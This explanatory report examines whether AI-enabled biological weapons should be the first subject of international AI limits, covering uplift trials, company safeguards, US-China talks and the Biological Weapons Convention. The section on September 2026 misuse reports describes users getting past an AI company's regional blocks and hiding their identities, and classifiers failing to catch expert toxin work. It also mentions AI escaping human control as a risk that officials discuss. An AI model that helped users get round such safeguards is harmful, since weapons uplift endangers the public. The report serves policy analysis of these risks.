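# AI-Enabled Biological Weapons as a Starting Point for International AI Limits

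## Why biological weapons are proposed as the first subject of AI limits

An AI-enabled biological weapon is one that AI helped someone design, make or use. Biological weapons, which long predate AI, use a disease-causing organism, or a toxin that an organism produces, against people, animals or crops. There is no public record of a biological attack in which AI played a part, but some diplomats, researchers and AI companies want the first international limits on advanced AI to address these weapons.

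Biological weapons look like an easier starting point for international AI limits than the other AI risks that worry governments. Armed forces and intelligence services want to use AI for cyberattacks and autonomous weapons themselves, and experts disagree about how likely AI systems are to escape human control. Heslop and Keep, in *The 2024 China-US AI Dialogue*, advised Washington and Beijing to concentrate on AI platforms that could help build biological and chemical weapons, because neither government wants terrorist groups to have them. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, reported that the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic had urged the UN Security Council to back a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

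### Two routes from AI to biological harm

General-purpose chatbots could enable a wider range of people to attempt harm. They run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from vast amounts of text, and they will explain a method or suggest why an experiment failed to someone who has never studied biology. Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences, to predict or design molecules or organisms. They are mostly useful to people who already know what to do with the output, and the worry is that they may increase what those experts can do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 meeting in Washington where more than 50 specialists discussed both kinds of tool. Some cautioned that patchy data and variable experiments still hold biology back, whatever the software can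 do.

AI-designed viruses have made the second worry concrete. In September 2025 a team from the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported working viruses whose whole genomes an AI model had written. A commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) linked the work to growing calls for international agreements on AI and biological weapons. The new viruses attack only bacteria, so they do not show whether a model could write a working genome for a virus that infects people.

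The two routes are also starting to merge. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven LLM agents, which are LLMs that can operate other software, and found that they could take the first steps in using biological tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an industry brief from the Frontier Model Forum, adds that agents may come to approximate functions that toolmakers have restricted. People could then get around a limit on only one kind of system by using the other.

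Both kinds of system are dual-use, meaning they can serve peaceful or harmful purposes. The knowledge that helps one person make a pathogen more dangerous can help another make a vaccine against it. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, Nathan Paxton argues that the use of a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intent. Even the user may not know what the work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

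### Four premises

The case for starting with biology combines four premises, and a reader can accept one while rejecting another.

Every state is vulnerable to biological weapons, because a contagious disease crosses borders and a government that released one could not count on sparing its own people. Defence is also expensive. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) put the cost of developing a complex vaccine at over $1 billion, and that of re-creating a dangerous virus at perhaps a ten-thousandth as much. This argument needs evidence that a plausible attack would spread, since some agents, such as anthrax, do not normally pass from person to person. It also needs evidence that AI adds to the danger, a separate question that most of the research addresses.

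The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, already bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, so nobody has to argue about whether they are legitimate. The case for starting with them still needs evidence that governments keep to the ban and accept that it covers AI work done long before any weapon exists, because a ban on a weapon does not by itself ban a model that could help make one.

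One argument for starting with biological weapons is that terrorists are a common enemy of governments. That argument needs evidence that terrorists want such weapons, that AI would help them in particular, and that governments fear them more than they fear each other's laboratories. History offers little evidence that terrorists want biological weapons. Mouton and colleagues found only 36 biological attacks, with a median death toll of zero, among 209,706 entries in a database covering 50 years of terrorism. Some expect this to change as barriers fall. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue that capabilities once confined to state programmes are spreading to new actors.

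A limit would sacrifice little competitive advantage if lawmakers could separate weapons work from medicine. They more or less can for a chatbot that refuses a narrow set of requests, but this looks doubtful for design tools. Harvard's Belfer Center credits these dual-use tools with faster drug discovery and better mRNA design, and wants the United States to keep its lead in them. Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, reported that the research institute RAND had recommended protecting some of the tools and datasets behind recent medical advances. Steph Guerra, lead author of RAND's recommendations, proposed tiers of access so that legitimate scientists could still reach the most sensitive data. That would reduce the loss of competitive advantage without eliminating it, and someone would have to decide which countries' scientists are legitimate.

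### What the uplift experiments found

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other resources available to them. Measuring it requires a comparison group that doesn't use the system. A chatbot that repeats what any search engine would find may look alarming but provide no uplift.

RAND ran an early test of this kind, and Mouton and colleagues reported it. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four invented scenarios. In each scenario one team had only the internet, and two teams had the internet plus one of two LLMs. They had seven weeks, and at most 80 hours per person, to write a plan. Eight specialists in biology or security then scored every plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless) on biological and on operational feasibility, and the researchers combined the two scores into one for viability:

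viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This is a geometric mean, and it punishes lopsided plans: scores of 9 and 1 give 3, where an ordinary average would give 5.

Plans written with an LLM averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for those from internet-only teams. A gap of this size would be unsurprising if the LLMs made no difference (p = 0.64). None of the plans was rated satisfactory. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quoted RAND's conclusion that LLMs "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Twelve teams are too few to support that conclusion. A team's make-up appeared to affect its score more than an LLM did, and no team did any laboratory work. The models dated from the summer of 2023, so the result is out of date.

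RAND itself published a contrary argument on 31 December 2025. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) disputed the idea that tacit knowledge, meaning skill that is learned by practice and hard to write down, keeps amateurs from making biological weapons. They cited a Norwegian extremist who managed difficult chemistry to build a bomb. They also asked three models from 2024 about producing a live virus from synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate. These dialogues are good evidence of what models can explain, but they do not measure uplift, because there was no comparison group and nobody followed the instructions in a laboratory.

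*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the research organisation Active Site, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use leading LLMs with the safety filters off, as well as the internet. Four of those 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 (6.6%) who had the internet alone. Because only nine people succeeded, the estimate is very imprecise, and the true success rate with LLMs could be anywhere from a quarter of the rate without them to more than two and a half times that rate.

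The partial results, however, tended to favor LLM users, who got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks in a statistical model gave an estimated improvement of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, but the range (0.74 to 2.62) is also consistent with no benefit. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Computer-based tasks gave a much clearer result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with LLMs achieved over 17% accuracy, compared with about 5% for those without. That is roughly three and a half times the accuracy; the headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. One long-form virology test showed no such gain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, infers that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work.

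That gap may be closing. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) reviewed transcripts from the Active Site trial and found that the LLMs had frequently given wrong advice, while models from 2026 did better. Part of the apparent skill barrier therefore came from LLM errors, which developers have since reduced. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, add that basic laboratory skills would be enough for the simplest kinds of misuse, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. A new laboratory trial would still be needed to show that better advice leads to more completed work.

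The newest company trial, described in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), was a small planning exercise for novices. It involved no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant. It compared Reflection's model with a rival LLM, so it tested what one more model adds to those already available, not what AI adds to the internet. British government testers also have mixed results. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that models improved on biology questions but still struggled to complete a design task from start to finish.

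All the trials described here tested people without much biological training, or teams playing terrorists. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that AI helps experts first, and that this help matters more. If that is right, the most reassuring results concern the less important risk.

Informed people therefore disagree about whether AI has crossed dangerous thresholds. Guerra told Owens in August 2026 that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", while Panjabi cites Bill Gates's warning that AI crossed several this year, including the capability for biological attack. Panjabi's own position seems the most defensible, that AI has advanced furthest in design and an attacker would still need materials, equipment and a laboratory. The danger is real enough to plan for, but the evidence for it is a trend in what models can do, and no one has demonstrated a case in which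 AI made a novice capable of such an attack.

### Company safeguards and the misuse reports of September 2026

AI companies have restricted their models' help with biology without waiting for proof of the danger. Anthropic said in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it could no longer give this assurance for its current models. It launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that restrict a wide range of dual-use biology questions. These safeguards rely largely on classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic also wants "trusted user" programmes, in which a company checks who customers are before giving them its strongest biological capabilities.

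The same report described five cases of biological misuse, three involving research on viruses and two involving the design of toxins or venoms. The users had bypassed Anthropic's regional blocks, and several had hidden who they were or what they were studying. Anthropic banned their accounts but did not claim that any of these working scientists intended harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* referred to "potential plots", a stronger description than the company's own. In one virus case, the classifiers had restricted the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help mostly clerical. In the toxin cases, the classifiers barely intervened because Anthropic had built them to keep novices away from known weapons, not to assess experts' work on new compounds. The same month, Google reported a single incident,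 in which a user tried to write a guide to developing a biological weapon.

These cases support the first premise more than the third. They show capable people seeking AI help with research that could be used to cause harm. But Anthropic associated the significant dual-use efforts with "state actors of concern", and a 30-day search of activity linked to such states' institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The best public evidence so far therefore mainly concerns government-supported scientists in rival states, rather than terrorists whom those states would regard as a common enemy.

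### Easy to make, hard to use

James Lewis of CEPA objects to the proposal on different grounds. He argues that biological weapons are "easy to create, but hard to use" because they are unpredictable, difficult to deploy and liable to infect the attacker. AI may help someone design a more sophisticated weapon, but it doesn't change these reasons for not using one. Lewis counts only two recorded uses, one in a salad bar and one in a subway car.

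The record also includes Japan's war in China, when its army spread plague and other diseases among Chinese civilians and killed large numbers of them. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians; five people died and 17 fell ill. Japan's campaign partly supports Lewis's argument, since disease also struck Japanese troops in 1942. The letters do not support it, because their crude means of delivery worked and anthrax posed little danger of rebounding in an epidemic. The FBI concluded that the letters were the work of an expert, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory who died before any trial.

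Lewis's own subway example does not show that the weapons are easy to make either. Mouton and colleagues attribute the failure of Aum Shinrikyo's botulinum toxin attack in Tokyo to the cult's poor understanding of the bacterium, which a good chatbot might improve.

Lewis's reasoning holds up best for states. A government has a population to protect and an adversary who can retaliate, and a slow, erratic weapon serves few military plans. A doomsday cult, by contrast, may not mind infecting its own members, and a lone attacker may only want to spread fear. According to a policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, whereas other governments mostly have to deter a state programme. Limits on AI cut off information, so they suit the terrorist threat better than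 the state one. But if Lewis is right that these weapons are of little use to governments, governments would at least give up little military power by accepting such limits.

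## Whether the United States, China and other governments share the concern

Many governments have signed statements of concern about AI and biology, but these don't oblige them to change anything they do. Under a limit, a government agrees to stop doing something specific, or to stop its companies from doing it, and other governments have some way to tell whether it has. Nearly everything the United States and China have published together on AI is a statement of concern, and little of it mentions biology.

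### The summit declarations

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first in a series of international AI safety summits, held in England. The United States, China and India signed, but Russia did not. The signatories wrote that they were "especially concerned" about what the most capable AI models might do in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and warned that the harm could be catastrophic. They resolved to identify shared risks, study them together, and develop their own policies, which could differ by country. The declaration mentions biotechnology but not biological weapons, and it does not require signatories to test, restrict or report on any model.

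In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU used much more specific wording. They singled out models that could give non-state actors real help in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, and they referred to the BWC. They also agreed to work on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation. No other summit text comes as close to describing a limit. China took part in the meeting but didn't sign, which is weak evidence that it objected to the biological passage, because the statement covered much else and the Chinese company Zhipu AI joined the safety commitments that developers made at the same summit.

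Later summits focused on other subjects. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that left out biological weapons. The United States and Britain refused to sign, and the British government complained that the text didn't deal properly with national security. In New Delhi a year later, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that called for secure and trustworthy AI in general terms and relied on voluntary measures.

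| Summit text | Wording on biology | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Particular concern about biotechnology | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Models that could help non-state actors obtain or use biological weapons | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | None | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | None specific | Signed | Signed |

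The United States and China have signed the same text only when its wording was broad. Four summits are a short record, and each host chose its own theme. Still, anyone who cites Bletchley as proof of a consensus on biological weapons has to explain why that consensus never became more precise.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The code of practice that the EU published in July 2025 to help them comply includes chemical and biological weapons among those risks. That same month, the Trump administration warned in its AI Action Plan that AI could open new ways for malicious actors to make harmful pathogens.

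### China's stated position

China's clearest statement on the subject is also in a domestic document. In September 2025, a standards committee working under the country's internet regulator published the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework warns that models pick up basic knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons from their training data, and that terrorists and extremists could use it to make such weapons, at which point existing controls would stop working. The first version, published a year earlier, had already advised developers to keep sensitive data about these weapons out of their training sets.

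The framework is non-binding guidance and contains no offer to other countries. It is still better evidence of real concern than a summit declaration, because it was written to advise Chinese developers about Chinese models. American and Chinese officials have separately described almost the same danger, that a private group will use AI to obtain a weapon.

Neither government has concluded from this that AI development should slow down. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in September, in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, that Trump's officials had flatly rejected appeals from AI companies to pace development. China's foreign ministry responded to the same appeals by warning against "fear-mongering". The ministry also wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. Its spokesman repeated that position the same month in Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ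 中国外交部* (2026), and said that China was willing to keep talking to Washington.

Chinese scholars disagree on how prominent biology should be. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collected their views around the Beijing summit of May 2026. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University named biosecurity as a field in which AI could give non-state actors the capacity to attack, and called for cooperation on narrow issues where both sides clearly share the risk. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University listed cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control and nuclear command among the subjects for cooperation, but not biology. She added that China would not accept compliance rules that the United States had defined alone.

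### The joint statement by NTI and its Chinese counterpart

The most detailed text with both American and Chinese signatures comes from outside government. In 2026, after Track II talks on biosecurity, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) published the *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*, which contains seven requests to the international community. Track II talks are held between non-government experts, often with their governments' knowledge.

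Two of the requests concern AI directly. The signatories ask governments to join international efforts to assess emerging biological risks, including those involving both AI and the life sciences, and to invest in technical guardrails for AI tools used in biology. Their firmest request is for mandatory synthesis screening, which would require makers of custom DNA and RNA to check who their customers are and what they order. They also call for rules against mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, which they believe nobody should ever create. The remaining requests are to make preventing non-state misuse a shared priority, to help experts write standards for overseeing dual-use research, and to keep training new biosecurity specialists.

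None of this would limit what an AI model can do or who can use it. The two organisations agreed on concrete measures for DNA orders and a type of organism, but for AI they agreed only on "guardrails". Their statement also addressed only non-state actors and left out what either government's own laboratories might do. That omission probably made agreement possible, but it excludes the kind of case that worried Anthropic most in September, which involved scientists linked to states.

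CACDA and NTI cannot bind anyone with their statement, which was signed by CACDA's secretary-general and an NTI vice president. Either government can ignore it without penalty. Such statements are useful mainly because they give officials wording that experts in both countries have already accepted. The subject has also come up outside these two organisations. R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in a separate Track II dialogue on AI and national security, discussed AI-enabled biological risk as a shared concern in a podcast, Hass and Edelman's *From Geneva* (2026).

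### The official talks

American and Chinese officials first met formally to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the poor result on mismatched delegations. The United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted to politics and trade. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years.

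Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices so that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". No official has come closer in public to making the case for starting with biology, but Bessent didn't mention it, and such a protocol would apply just as well to criminal hackers. The Chinese announcement gave no details of what the talks would cover.

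The aim Bessent announced in May also conflicts with how China releases models. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone, including non-state actors, can download them. MacCarthy and Schonander advise Washington not to press Beijing on this, because China would see the pressure as a disguised attempt to hold back its AI industry. If they are right, Bessent's aim may require something China is very unwilling to discuss. But Bessent told Curi and Caputo in September that he expected the discussions to cover both open and closed models.

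Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York later that month. China's commerce ministry called their exchange the first AI dialogue and described it as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Days later, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had adopted the term. Beijing's own account still used "AI".

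Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes a Chinese pledge from the September meeting to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", which could include biological misuse. Lonergan notes that the arrangement has no means of enforcement or verification, and classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that lets each rival see more of what the other is doing. Neither government has explained what counts as an incident. If an American company found a foreign laboratory using its model for suspicious work on a virus, an official could not tell from anything published so far whether to use the channel.

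The United States and China had promised another exchange by November. When a reporter asked in October when it would take place and who would attend, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman referred the question to the responsible department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. The governments had not announced a date by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

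Two days later Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met for about an hour in Shenzhen. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in major military decisions, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. Neither account of the November meeting describes a separate session of the dialogue the two presidents had set up.

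No published agenda included biology. Bessent expected the American side to bring up pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions, while China's summary mentioned only risks and benefits. A discussion of pre-release checks could easily extend to biological risks, since American developers already test for them, but neither government has publicly said that it will.

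### Lewis's conditions for an agreement

James Lewis of CEPA, who doubts that biological weapons are of much use to anyone, also considers calls for an international agreement premature. In his view, an agreement requires the major powers to see the same danger, agree that they must act on it, and keep the number of parties small. American and Soviet leaders met these conditions after the Cuban Missile Crisis because they remembered a world war and feared a nuclear war. Lewis found nothing comparable for AI. Russia's thinking was unclear, China seemed to believe that it could manage the risks without pausing development, and the Trump administration preferred to talk about trade.

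Lewis wrote before the talks of 2026, which have made part of his argument out of date. Presidents have now discussed AI at three meetings in seven months, which looked unlikely when he wrote. Judging by their domestic documents, Washington and Beijing do seem to share the narrow concern that terrorists could use AI to make a weapon. But they haven't shown that they agree to act on it together. Lewis's remark about trade has held up rather well, since the Treasury Secretary leads for the United States and the dialogue began inside a trade negotiation.

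Governments may find it harder to agree on how many countries should take part. China wants the UN at the centre, but Lewis thinks the UN is the wrong place to begin because every additional participant makes agreement more difficult. The United States and China could start alone, but that would leave out Russia, which inherited the largest known biological weapons programme. Lewis also suspects that China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down. He writes that in past talks on conventional arms, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

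Lewis could imagine two forms of agreement. Leaders could promise not to use AI in research on advanced biological weapons, or negotiators could set technical thresholds, like the range and payload thresholds that the Missile Technology Control Regime uses to control missile exports. He thought the promise was politically unlikely and that no one yet understood AI well enough to set the thresholds. The promise looks easier to obtain after the events of 2026, but it would add little because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids developing such weapons by any method.

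### Talking without negotiating

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, accept that the United States and China are not ready for an agreement and conclude that they shouldn't try to negotiate one. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models and reduce risks. Their short list of subjects includes models that make it easier to create or use biological weapons, alongside cyberattacks and unreliable systems that could damage critical infrastructure. Under their proposal, neither government would make its safeguards conditional on the other's.

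MacCarthy and Schonander cite two other specialists who want more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, would seek agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo thinks the two governments could define red lines in several areas, including biosecurity. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that red lines require a minimum of trust, which only a long period of exchanges could build.

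In 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of nuclear weapons. Each thought this wise whatever the other did, so their officials had to negotiate only the timing and setting of the announcement. A similar statement could work for biology, since neither government wants its companies' AI models to help terrorists.

However, biology is a harder subject for technical exchange than MacCarthy and Schonander acknowledge. To compare biological tests in any detail, experts would have to discuss which dangerous tasks a model can do and where its safeguards fail, and each side would worry about what the other's military might learn. The two sides could exchange testing methods without sharing results, which would be useful but wouldn't show either government whether the other's models were safe.

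### How rivalry could create the danger

Nathan Paxton, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative on the day of the September summit, argues that the contest over AI could itself make biological weapons more likely. He draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who found that leaders tend to assume the worst about each other's ambiguous actions and that suspicion in one area spreads to others. Prominent Americans say the United States must keep its lead in AI and lock China out of the gains, and some of them also say the technology could end humanity. A Chinese official who hears both claims may reasonably ask what Washington intends to do with its lead, and may revise his view of American intentions on biological weapons too. If China then expanded its biological defences, the United States could take that as preparation for an attack, a pattern political scientists call a security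 dilemma.

Paxton theorizes about what could happen and doesn't claim that China has already changed its assessment. But the conditions he describes are real. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank access to Claude Mythos, its most capable model at the time, and the US government still restricts that line of models to approved American users. If the Chinese government already distrusted Washington, it could see a biological limit that came with such restrictions as another way to keep China behind.

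Paxton and Lewis therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same rivalry. Lewis treats the lack of a shared sense of danger as a reason to wait. If Paxton is right, waiting is itself dangerous, because without talks each side is left to its suspicions about the other. Paxton makes the stronger case for starting talks, since talking requires little of either side. The case for an agreed limit is weaker, because a government that suspects its rival of a secret weapons programme will want proof of compliance before it accepts one.

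### Biology and the rival starting points

So far, the public record of the talks doesn't show that biology is an easier place to start than the alternatives, though supporters of starting there assume it is.

| Starting point | What Washington and Beijing have agreed | Place in the 2026 talks |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Both presidents affirmed it in 2024 | Extended to major military decisions, by the American account |
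| Loss of control over AI | General statements that AI must stay under human control | Reported as a main subject for the incident channel |
| Cyberattacks | No restraint specific to AI | Helped to prompt the talks; a source of accusations |
| Biological weapons | Concern about biotechnology at Bletchley; the BWC's general ban | Not on any published agenda |

Limits on AI in nuclear weapons have progressed furthest, although the progress is modest. Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding as a commitment by both presidents, while the Chinese account mentioned only human control of AI in general. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how it would work. The understanding also required little concession, because neither country's leaders want a machine to start a war. Agreeing on the details would be harder. Sun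 Chenghao, another Tsinghua scholar, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

Officials have taken up loss of control more readily than biological weapons, even though doubts about whether AI systems will escape human control are one reason for starting with biology. The Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported that the United States and China wanted a common understanding of major risks such as runaway AI agents. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes how American researchers had already visited Shanghai and Beijing that April to argue for cooperation on loss of control, and came away convinced that there was a basis for structured dialogue. This risk is easier for the two governments to discuss because neither needs to accuse the other of wanting a runaway system.

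Cyberattacks did more than any other danger to bring about the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the renewed interest to Anthropic's announcement in April that Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in widely used software. But the United States and China use cyberattacks against each other, and Bessent returned from Shenzhen complaining of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. Governments can warn each other about cyber incidents far more easily than they can promise restraint.

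Biology is the only one of these topics with a treaty under which the United States and China have already renounced the weapon. Biology's absence from the agenda might mean that officials consider the matter settled, have more urgent worries, or expect an argument about each other's laboratories. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said the two governments may want to build trust by beginning with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, which he contrasted with AI (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

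## What the Biological Weapons Convention can and cannot do

The BWC already makes AI-enabled biological weapons illegal for 190 states, by the count in SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. These states include the United States, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. But the treaty contains no rule about AI models, and its members have no agreed way to check one another's compliance.

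### What the articles mean for AI

Article I defines the banned weapons by their purpose. States promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or equipment designed to deliver them for hostile use. The article does not list forbidden organisms. The same bacterium is legal in a vaccine plant and illegal in a warhead, regardless of how it was produced. A virus designed as a weapon with an AI model is therefore already illegal. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) calls this definition future-proof and advises governments not to reopen it.

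A watchlist of dangerous organisms would quickly become outdated. Zakaria and Naik (2025) point out in *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* that scientists can now turn seemingly harmless organisms into dangerous ones, so governments that relied on the list might feel safer than they were.

Because the treaty bans a purpose, somebody has to prove that purpose, which NTI considers the treaty's critical weakness. This is hard with a freezer full of bacteria and harder with software. A biological design tool is not an agent, a toxin or a means of delivery, and almost any developer can point to a medical use for it. Article I would apply to a government that built a model to design weapons, but not to a company that published a powerful design tool for drug researchers, even if terrorists later used it.

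Article IV comes closest to providing a basis for limits on AI. It obliges each state to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its own territory, so it covers terrorists as well as governments. A government could decide that prevention now includes making AI companies test their models for biological risks or check who uses the strongest ones, but it could also decide that a criminal law against making biological weapons is enough, and nobody has the authority to overrule it. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, separately requires every UN member to keep biological weapons from non-state actors, but governments have been slow to follow up. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) reports that 185 of 193 members had filed the compulsory first report, but only 38 had submitted a plan of action.

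A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. The Council can investigate, but any of its five permanent members can veto an inquiry. Russia tried both routes in 2022 over American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. The consultations did not resolve the dispute, and the Council rejected Russia's request for an investigation.

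A government could use these routes if it learned from an AI company that scientists at a foreign state institute were using the company's model for suspicious work on viruses, as Anthropic reported in September. The institute's government could reply that the scientists were working on a vaccine. The company's records would show what the scientists had asked the model, but usually not why.

Article X gives states a right to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. *BWC Article X* (2025) explains that in practice each state decides for itself what this obliges it to do. Importing countries have argued for decades that Western export controls violate the spirit of the article. If a few rich countries reserved the best biological AI models for approved users, they would revive that argument in a new form. The rich countries could truthfully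 reply that Article X protects only peaceful work and that they can't always tell who is doing it, but this would not satisfy a university in Lagos or Tehran that had been refused access for malaria research.

### Why members cannot check on each other

Peaceful and hostile biological work use much of the same equipment and many of the same methods, so an inspector may not be able to tell which a laboratory is doing. Staff can also clean a site quickly before inspectors arrive. Even honest governments have reasons to keep inspectors out, because they could learn a drug company's production methods or the gaps in a country's biological defences.

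The Soviet Union exploited this from the beginning. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how Moscow set up a large programme based on new genetic techniques around the time Richard Nixon ended the American one in November 1969. The Soviet Union then helped negotiate the treaty and kept its programme going, partly inside the nominally civilian organisation Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no one could force them to give a better answer.

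Western governments learned how large the programme was from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, left in October 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, followed in 1992, according to a presentation from the University of Maryland research centre CISSM (2019). The treaty had been in force for more than 14 years when Pasechnik left. Even after their accounts, the military's part of the programme, which was larger than Biopreparat's, is still unknown in the open literature, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute. A future programme that used AI to do the work of some of its scientists would have fewer people who could defect.

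Countries still have no neutral body to ask whether an accusation of biological weapons work is true. In April 2025 the US State Department accused North Korea of running a national offensive biological weapons programme, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). The department also claimed that China's military was using AI in biological and toxin research with potential military applications, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

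Member states came closest to creating a verification system when they began negotiating a legally binding protocol to the treaty in 1995. It would have required them to declare relevant facilities and accept visits to them. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, ended that effort on 25 July 2001, when he rejected the 218-page draft and said that no change to it would help. USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives his reasons in full.

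Mahley's main argument was a comparison with chemical weapons. Only a limited number of plants make the key ingredients for chemical weapons, and they are easy to recognise, so inspectors can visit all of them and an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself. Biology has no such small, recognisable set of facilities. Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and that they changed constantly. Inspectors would therefore see an almost random sample, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. The visits would also put commercial and defence secrets at risk, and the United States had the most to lose because it had declared the largest biodefence programme.

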